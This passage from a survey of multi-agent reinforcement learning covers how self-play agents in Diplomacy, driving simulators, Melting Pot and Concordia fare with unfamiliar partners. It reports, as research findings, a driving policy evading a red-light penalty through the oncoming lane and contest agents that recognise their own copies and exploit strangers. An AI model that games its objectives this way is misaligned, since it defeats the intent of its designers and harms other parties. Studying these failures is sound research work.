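when new opponents replace the ones it expects. In each two-player game, an opponent can hurt the agent only by gaining at its expense, and it can gain at most γ. There are n − 1 opponents, and the last term covers the error of the approximation. In the three-player example, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the bound is 2, exactly what player 0 loses.

A small δ solves a second problem. In games with more than two players, the copies' choices become correlated during training under many self-play algorithms, as drivers' choices are by a traffic light. The copies therefore learn strategies that work only in combination, and an agent loses that coordination when it meets strangers. In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the strategies still form an equilibrium without that coordination.

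MacQueen and Wright tested the bound on three-player Leduc poker, a game with eight cards. Among strategies from separate self-play runs, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004. The bound was about 2.5 times the largest loss they measured. They conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold 'em has a similar structure, which would explain why agents trained by self-play have beaten professionals at it.

They then tried Tiny Hanabi, a three-player relative of the card game in the previous section. The first player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals. All three players get 1 if the other two both choose the action that matches the hand, and 0 otherwise. Players trained in separate runs learned opposite meanings for the signals, so players from different runs could lose the whole payoff of 1 when they played together. Here γ was about 0 and δ was 0.5, which gives a bound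 of 1.

The bound gives no useful protection in any common-payoff game. In Tiny Hanabi, the players' payoffs add up to either 3 or 0, but a constant-sum game has to approximate both with a single total. The best choice is 1.5, which leaves each player's payoff off by 0.5. In general, δ is at least half the range of the common payoff, so the bound allows the agent to lose the entire range.

### Diplomacy from scratch

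Diplomacy combines both difficulties. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, all players write orders for their units at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. Two players who want to attack a third usually have to coordinate, because a support order works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's plans from their moves. If the game ends in a draw, the players split one point in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts. Equally good players average one-seventh of a point, or 14.3%.

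Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, far too many to compare. DORA therefore trains as follows:

1. One network proposes promising orders for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions that would result.
2. The program treats the current turn as a matrix game between these proposals and approximates an equilibrium.
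3. It tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the best new combination if it improves on the equilibrium.
4. All players act on the equilibrium, and the program trains both networks on the result.

DORA first learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it without limit beforehand, it averaged 78% after a correction for luck. Bots that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of their games. An exact equilibrium strategy would have limited them to 50% on average across the two sides, so DORA beat top players without having learned the kind of strategy to which the guarantee applies.

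In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on human games. The "human start" agent used DORA's learning method but began with networks trained on human games. During training, its proposed moves came from a fixed network that imitated people.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
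| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% as the lone agent among copies of the other. A difference in skill can't explain this, because the stronger agent should have scored above that level. Each seems to play well only among agents that share its habits. DORA's shortfall was much smaller than SearchBot's, though, at about two standard errors. The two DORA runs are cleaner evidence, because they differed only in their random seed and each still did badly among copies of the other.

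### Staying close to human play

A follow-up by many of the same researchers kept self-play but penalised unusual moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate moves from human games. During self-play, each player then chose its policy π to maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

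where u is the player's expected score given what the others do. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when π matches τ and grows as π favours moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the planning calculation settles, the player picks each action a with probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

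Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the second is worth 0.05 more. The agent picks the better move about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with λ = 0.01. If the two moves are equally good, the agent copies the human frequencies at every value of λ, so even a weak penalty can settle a choice between equally good conventions.

When it plans, the agent, named Diplodocus, draws each player's λ from a range to represent people who stick to common moves to different degrees. It then plays with a low λ itself, so it looks for a strong reply to the human-like play it predicts.

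The researchers tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six people, who knew that one player was a bot but not which one. Four bots played 50 games each. They included two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, and BRBot, which had learned the best response to the imitation policy.

| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
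|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, and the ranking covers the 43 participants, including bots, who played at least five games. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clear, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. DORA scored close to 14.3%, roughly average for this mixed group. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing the agents' names all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

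An agent that started with an imitation policy learned from human data, but then trained without the penalty, drifted away from human play. In games among a mixed group of bots, it averaged 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

### Learning a convention from a few observations

Diplodocus needed enough human games to train a model of how people play. An agent may need much less if it only has to find out which of several conventions a group follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, added a small set D of observed situations and actions to self-play. Each agent maximises its expected return plus

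$$\lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

which rewards a policy for giving high probability to the actions that group members took.

In a traffic game, ten agents on a grid gained reward for reaching goals and lost more for colliding. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and agents did badly when placed in a group that drove on the other side. Self-play with only 20 observations of an existing group, two for each agent, learned that group's convention. Imitating the same observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver, because the driving skills came from self-play and the observations were needed only to show which side to drive on.

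The method also worked in a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid, where agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rewards to train a pair of agents that hunted the stag, then used observations of that pair to train new agents on the original rewards. Many of the new agents learned to hunt the stag, and they outperformed pairs trained by self-play.

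Both results assume that the group already follows an equilibrium, so the learner has to consider only a few possible policies. The partners were also trained agents, not people, and had no reason to stop cooperating once they shared a convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich left partly conflicting interests to later work.

### One policy for every road user

Drivers in real traffic have partly opposed interests, because all of them want to avoid a crash but each would like the others to give way. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at once in a simulator called Gigaflow. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days of training and used no human driving data.

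Each agent learned from its own rewards, which covered reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying red lights and stop signs. The program gave each agent random weights for these rewards and included them in its input. The weights work like the types described earlier, so one policy can drive cautiously in one car and run red lights in another. Agents can't observe one another's weights, so each has to drive among cars with unknown priorities. During training, the agents learned to merge in turn where lanes joined, get through crowded roundabouts and clear occasional gridlock.

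The trained policy beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed all the collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

None of this shows how the policy would drive among people. On Waymax and nuPlan, versions of a rule-based program called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe some of the tests as driving among recorded human drivers. On Waymax, those cars followed routes that people had driven, but no person reacted to the policy. The policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents in a self-play test, where the other drivers were copies of it.

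How a self-trained driving policy performs among copies of itself can be a poor guide to how it performs in other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-trained policies among other self-trained cars and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Collision rates still differed between the two kinds of traffic after 100 billion steps of training. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied reward weights with producing policies that generalise better.

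*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned in self-play also transfers to real-world observations after some adaptation. That helps a car interpret its sensor data but doesn't ensure that it behaves as other drivers expect.

### Which rules of the road emerged?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they eventually want to deploy the policies. They then set up situations to test particular traffic rules. No rule in the table had its own reward.

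| Situation | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts in the wrong lane for a turn | 128 | It changed lanes first in all but one |
| Two cars meet where a side road has a stop line | 63 | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| A pedestrian waits at a crossing | 64 | The car stopped in 39% |
| A pedestrian walks across | 64 | The car gave way in 85%, usually by passing behind |

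The cars took turns at junctions, but they didn't follow the legal order. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 scenarios. A collision penalty encourages any rule that gets one car to wait, and two copies of the policy will follow the same one because they run the same network. But a person on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

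Dependence on cooperative partners also caused problems in benchmark tests. When the car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, both sometimes braked and then stayed stopped because neither would yield.

The simulator's designers set the rule about which side to drive on by giving lanes a direction and rewarding cars for following it. Without such lanes, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's game, agents trained by self-play can settle on either side.

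The program also penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own side of the road. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Most of the other violations arose because the benchmark defined running a red light differently from the program.

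The evidence on stop signs is less clear. Sisask and colleagues did not reward their policies for stopping at them, and the policies often drove through. Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran stop signs on the same benchmark, and the description of its rewards includes a penalty for doing so. But Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements about that penalty in the Gigaflow paper, and the two policies also differed in size and training maps.

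Gigaflow is weak evidence about pedestrians because, as *SHRED* (2026) points out, Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same simplified vehicle model as its cars. SHRED gives each kind of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards, and it also uses no human data.

### Adding human driving data

Some researchers use human data to keep self-play close to human driving, much as Diplodocus stays close to human Diplomacy. *SPACeR* (2025) describes an earlier method, Human-Regularized PPO, that does this with a small number of human demonstrations. SPACeR itself rewards agents for behaviour to which a large model of human driving assigns high probability, and reports results competitive with the best imitation methods. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also combines self-play with a small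 amount of human data.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects that such penalties tie a policy to the situations and habits in the recorded data, when self-play could explore beyond them. How serious this is depends on the strength of the penalty. Which of two cars goes first at a junction may make little difference to their total delay, so a weak penalty could be enough to select the order that people use. The car could still depart from human habits where it had much to gain.

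Stopping for a waiting pedestrian is harder to teach this way, because it delays the driver and brings no benefit in self-play. Sisask and colleagues suggest a direct penalty for driving past someone who is waiting to cross. They have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line, so they see human data as a possible alternative to a reward for that behavior.

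## How is cooperation with unfamiliar players measured in mixed-motive games?

Researchers measure cooperation by placing trained agents in a game with unfamiliar players and recording the agents' scores. The main test of this kind is Melting Pot, a suite of simulated games. The scores depend heavily on which unfamiliar players the designers choose, and a high score doesn't always mean that an agent cooperated. In a 2023 contest on Melting Pot, the winning team wrote its policies by hand, and some leading entries were designed to recognise their own copies and treat other players worse.

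### Why a self-play score misleads

In the stag hunt from the first section, an agent that always hunts stag earns 4 with its copies, and an agent that always hunts hare earns 1. Now suppose both agents play with strangers, a fifth of whom hunt hare while the rest hunt stag:

- The stag hunter expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2.
- The hare hunter expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

The ranking reverses when more than a twelfth of the unfamiliar players hunt hare. A self-play score can't show this because a stag hunter's copies never hunt hare.

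Cross-play tests from cooperative games detect coordination failures, but in mixed-motive games a partner can also exploit the agent, and the agent can earn a high score by exploiting its partner.

### How Melting Pot works

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) motivate the suite with the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars therefore have to cooperate both with unfamiliar drivers and with one another.

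Melting Pot tests agents with players who never appear in their training. Agents can train in a game, called a substrate, for as long as their designers like. During the test, a background population of these unfamiliar players fills some of the seats, and the agents can't train further. A substrate combined with a particular background population is called a scenario.

The background players are trained agents, or bots. Their designers usually train them with special rewards for a particular behaviour, which is easier than training them on the game's own rewards. For more complex behaviour, the designers train several simple skills and link them with a short program. In Clean Up, for example, players eat apples that stop growing if a river gets too dirty. One bot in this game cleans the river only when others are cleaning it.

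The main measure is the average return of the agents under test, called their per-capita return. If m of the players are test agents and $R_i$ is agent i's expected return, it is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i.$$

The returns of the background players don't count.

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games for 2 to 16 players and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 scenarios, and added full support for games in which players have different roles.

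### Residents and visitors

In a resident scenario, the test agents are the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating with a few unfamiliar background players present. In a visitor scenario, the test agents are the minority, and the scenario often tests whether they can notice and follow the background players' conventions.

One visitor scenario uses Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which 16 players plant and eat berries of three colours. A player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. Four test agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. A field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture, so even an agent that prefers red would get more than twice as much reward from an all-green field as from a mixed one, if it eats whatever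 ripens. The visitors therefore do best by accepting the green convention.

The proportion of strangers can decide which policy scores higher. Suppose N players meet in random pairs, the m test agents all use policy y and the background players all use policy x. With u(y, x) as the payoff of y against x, each test agent expects

$$b\,u(y, y) + (1-b)\,u(y, x), \qquad b = \frac{m-1}{N-1}.$$

This expression also defined the similarity equilibrium earlier, but here b is the chance of meeting another test agent. If only one player is a test agent, b is 0 and the test measures only how y does against x. When every player is a test agent, b is 1 and the test measures what happens when everyone uses y.

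In a stag hunt with eight players, seven stag hunters visited by one hare hunter earn 2 each on average, but six stag hunters visited by two hare hunters earn 0. Agents that always hunt hare earn 1 in both cases, so one extra visitor changes which policy looks better.

### One policy in every seat

Melting Pot also includes universalization scenarios, which have no background players. When a training method produces several policies for one game, the program draws one separately for each test agent's seat in ordinary scenarios. In a universalization scenario, it draws a single policy and puts a copy in every seat.

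Leibo and colleagues trained a separate network for each player, so scenarios in which one policy controlled every player could test whether the agents relied on fixed roles. In a game about running chemical reactions, the OPRE method did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly in these. Some of its agents had learned specialised roles and depended on others to do the remaining work.

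The ordinary scenarios also penalise fixed roles. If a team has eight specialists and the program draws eight players from them independently, it picks each specialist exactly once only 0.24% of the time. Agents can still divide the work if they choose their roles during the game.

A universalization scenario, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, repeats the training game for agents that share an unlabelled network, so it adds nothing to the self-play score. If the agents have labels, the result depends on whether each copy gets a different label. For example, two agents that have learned "agent 1 picks the first action, agent 2 picks the second" win the XOR game every time, but two copies of agent 1 never win because both pick the first action.

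This test is also weaker than the simple Kantian equilibrium. It measures how well everyone does under the trained policy but doesn't check whether another common policy would be better.

### Turning returns into scores

Games pay out very different amounts, so Melting Pot rescales returns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The worst and best returns come from the agents being compared, which include a player that acts at random and an "exploiter" that trains directly on the test scenario for its own reward. These two were meant to mark the bottom and top of the scale, but often did not.

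In 16 scenarios of the second version, the original exploiter did no better than the random player. Some bots were too strong for it to learn against, and in other games its selfishness kept it from cooperating. Agapiou and colleagues trained better exploiters for five of these scenarios. In the other 11, the top of the scale may be too low, which would make ordinary agents look better than they are.

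The bottom of the scale can also make scores misleading. In the game Coins, selfish agents get returns of about zero and cooperative agents get large positive returns, but the random player gets a large negative return. If the random player got −100 and the best agent got 5, an agent with a return of 0 would score 0.95. All the trained methods scored well on Coins, although none had learned to cooperate. In one kitchen scenario, the random player did best because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

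### How agents trained for the group fared

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that learned from the average of all players' returns. Overall, the selfish versions scored higher. In the stag hunt, two of the prosocial methods did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random with unfamiliar players. These prosocial agents had trained only with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them.

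Prosocial agents did better in some games. In Clean Up, only they learned policies significantly better than random. An agent gains little by cleaning the river alone, so selfish agents had little reason to learn to do it. In the second version, prosocial agents also scored highest in several other games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. It is hard to say why the stag hunt result changed from the first version, because the second added scenarios and altered the training.

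The learning method that ranked last of the three in 2021 ranked first in 2022, after gaining a module that rescales rewards. Agapiou and colleagues think this module explains most of the improvement. They warn against using the results to judge any method, because they did not tune each one carefully.

Prosocial agents usually raised the background players' average return, which the main score ignores. They did not do so in games where they had failed to learn the task.

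### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used four of the games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Territory, in which players claim walls for reward and can attack one another. Over 600 people took part. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios before submitting agents to be tested on 51 hidden ones. Scores used a different scale, on which 1 meant matching the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*, and 8 of the 23 final teams scored above 1.

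For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Each team could also enter up to three agents, and only its best final score counted. Both rules probably raised the scores somewhat.

The successful entries used many methods, including reinforcement learning, changes to the rewards, imitation and hand-written rules. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the high score* that the winner relied on hand-written policies for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes such an entry by the team Marlshmallows, which it lists first among the top six.

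In Clean Up, the team's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others at the wall harvest apples. The cleaners stop if they see enough other players in the water. This is a hand-written solution to the symmetry-breaking problem described earlier, because the agents all follow the same rule but take different roles based on their positions.

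In Territory, the agents start with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour doesn't perform the same sequence, the agent treats it as a stranger. The agents then claim unclaimed walls and strangers' walls, and attack strangers within reach. The opening sequence serves the same purpose as the handshakes that Sarkar and colleagues found in Overcooked.

### High scores from exploiting strangers

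The scoring rule encourages agents to recognise one another. Suppose eight players meet in random pairs to play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and the background players always cooperate. The test agents would earn the following.

| Policy of the test agents | One visitor, seven background players | Seven residents, one background player |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1.57 |
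| Cooperate only with copies | 5 | 3.29 |

A visitor does well by always defecting, but residents who always defect do badly because they mostly meet one another. Using both kinds of scenario therefore discourages simple defection. But an agent that cooperates only with its copies gets the best score in both, while the lone background player in the resident scenario gets nothing.

One contest team, rookie, wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in the prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate only weakly with strangers, or even defect against them. Some of the public scenarios also contained bots that retaliated only after a second defection. The team thought these bots encouraged defection, because an agent could defect once against each of them without being punished.

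In one Clean Up scenario, the background players would start cleaning if a test agent did. The test agents lined up to identify one another, got a background player to start cleaning, and then spent all their time eating apples. Their high return came partly from the background players' cooperation.

### Whose return should count?

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measure as the sum of all players' returns. But they ranked each team only by its own agents' returns. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do well while helping the group, but in some of them it could also do well without helping.

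Agapiou and colleagues reject the total return as a main measure for the whole suite because it is always zero in zero-sum games. That objection doesn't apply to the contest, which used only mixed-motive games.

Total return has a different weakness, which is that it rewards agents for letting others exploit them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives the pair a total of 5, while defecting against it gives them 2. An agent that always cooperates would therefore get the best possible score whatever its partner does. Reporting the test agents' and the strangers' returns separately avoids having to choose a single measure. An agent that raises both returns has found a way to cooperate, while one that raises its own at the strangers' expense has probably exploited them.

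### Did the best entries need to cooperate?

Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each hidden scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels. For each entry, they estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each label j and a "base chance" ρ of success when a label is absent. The predicted score on a scenario is the product of seven factors, one per label. The factor for label j is $\theta_j$ if the scenario has that label and ρ if it doesn't.

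Higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation made little difference.

The base chance, ρ, is weak evidence for this because it is closely tied to an entry's overall score. The model predicts a score of ρ⁷ for a scenario with none of the seven labels, and ρ⁶ times the corresponding ability for a scenario with one. Most labels apply to few scenarios, so an entry that scores well overall will tend to have a high ρ even if it cooperates well. The estimates for reciprocity and conventions are more informative, but they are uncertain because few scenarios have those labels. Some labels, such as teaching and sanctioning, can't be told apart because they apply to exactly the same scenarios.

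### The Concordia contest

A contest in 2024 applied the same idea to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of situation that agents handle in ordinary language:

- friends choose which pub to visit
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike
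- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

A language model acts as game master. It reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens.

All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They wrote only the surrounding program, which controls what is stored in the model's memory and which questions it is prompted with before acting. The organisers hid the test scenarios and gave each agent a character with its own life history, so teams couldn't design for a particular role.

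The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

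The five best entries and the baseline then played one another. The organisers rated the agents on the Elo scale, a chess rating system that estimates how often one player will beat another. The two sets of ratings were as follows.

| Entry | Held-out scenarios (rank of 26) | Among finalists (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
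| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

The leader in the first stage came last in the second. Part of this may be noise, since only 24 points separated first place from fourth in the first stage, and a lead of that size means winning about 53% of comparisons. But the leader also fell from 111 points above the baseline to 26 below it, which suggests that its success depended on who the other players were.

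The first-stage ranks also depended on how the organisers combined the results. The eventual winner ranked between 2nd and 13th under the five methods they tried. In the final, the same three entries took the top three places under every method.

In the main text, Smith and colleagues say the scores are based on the proportion of players who cooperate, but in the appendix they say the scores are based on each agent's own return. These descriptions agree only if cooperating always increases an agent's own return. The organisers designed most of the scenarios so that it would, which gives agents fewer opportunities for the kind of exploitation seen in the Melting Pot contest.

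The low average score is weak evidence about current language models, because Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. There were also only 14 hidden scenarios.

### Using the games without the tests

Researchers can also use the Melting Pot games without the original background players. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), all the agents train in the game, and some then serve as fixed teammates for the others. Partners from the same training process may have similar habits, so this is probably an easier test than playing with bots built separately.

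Average scores also depend on which games are tested. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested agents on four of the suite's 50 games. It chose three because earlier methods' scores varied least on them and one because the scores varied most on it. An average over these four can't be compared with an average over all 50.

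### What cross-play tables add

A cross-play table can be built without designing a background population. Each pair needs only one number in a common-payoff game but two in a mixed-motive game, because the partners can earn different amounts.

The bargaining experiment by Piche and colleagues shows why both an agent's own reward and the pair's total matter. Against a greedy partner, the agent trained with Advantage Alignment earned more than the one trained on summed rewards. But the pair's total was higher with the summed-reward agent, at 68.1 per round compared with 56.2.

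A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a good sign in a cooperative game, but it can be meaningless in a mixed-motive one. Two greedy bargainers who never cooperate do equally badly whether or not they come from the same training run, so they show no gap.

Cross-play also tests agents only against behaviour that the training methods happen to produce. If every method produces greedy agents, the table won't show how an agent treats a cooperator or responds to a partner who punishes defection. Designers of a background population can include such players deliberately, though their choice affects the ranking. The two kinds of test are complementary, and Concordia used both.

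### Training with varied partners

Agents that fail with strangers can be trained with a wider range of partners. In the Melting Pot contest, the entrant rookie added scripted players to the training games, including a selfish one in Clean Up, and reported that its agents performed better. The gain depends on what the new partners do. Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy without a reciprocity term, even when they also played older versions of themselves.

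Training with varied partners can reduce cooperation. If a fifth of the training partners always hunt hare and an agent can't tell which kind it has met, its best response is to hunt hare every time, which earns an average of 2.6, compared with 1.2 for hunting stag. If all agents learn this, each will earn 1 when they play one another.

Agents can do better if they play several rounds with the same partner and adapt. Suppose each pairing lasts ten rounds, and four-fifths of the strangers always hunt stag while the rest always hunt hare. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

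| Policy | With its own copies | With the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 4 | 1.20 |
| Always hare | 1 | 2.60 |
| Stag first, then copy the partner's last move | 4 | 3.18 |
| Hare first, then copy the partner's last move | 1 | 3.32 |

Both adaptive policies do far better with strangers than the fixed policies do. The one that starts with hare earns slightly more with strangers because it avoids the loss of 10 in the first round. But two copies that start with hare will never hunt stag, so training only with these strangers would select a policy that fails with its own copies. Training only with copies would give an agent no reason to prefer the third policy to always hunting stag, which does much worse with strangers. An agent therefore needs to train with both kinds of partner to learn the third policy, which does well with both.
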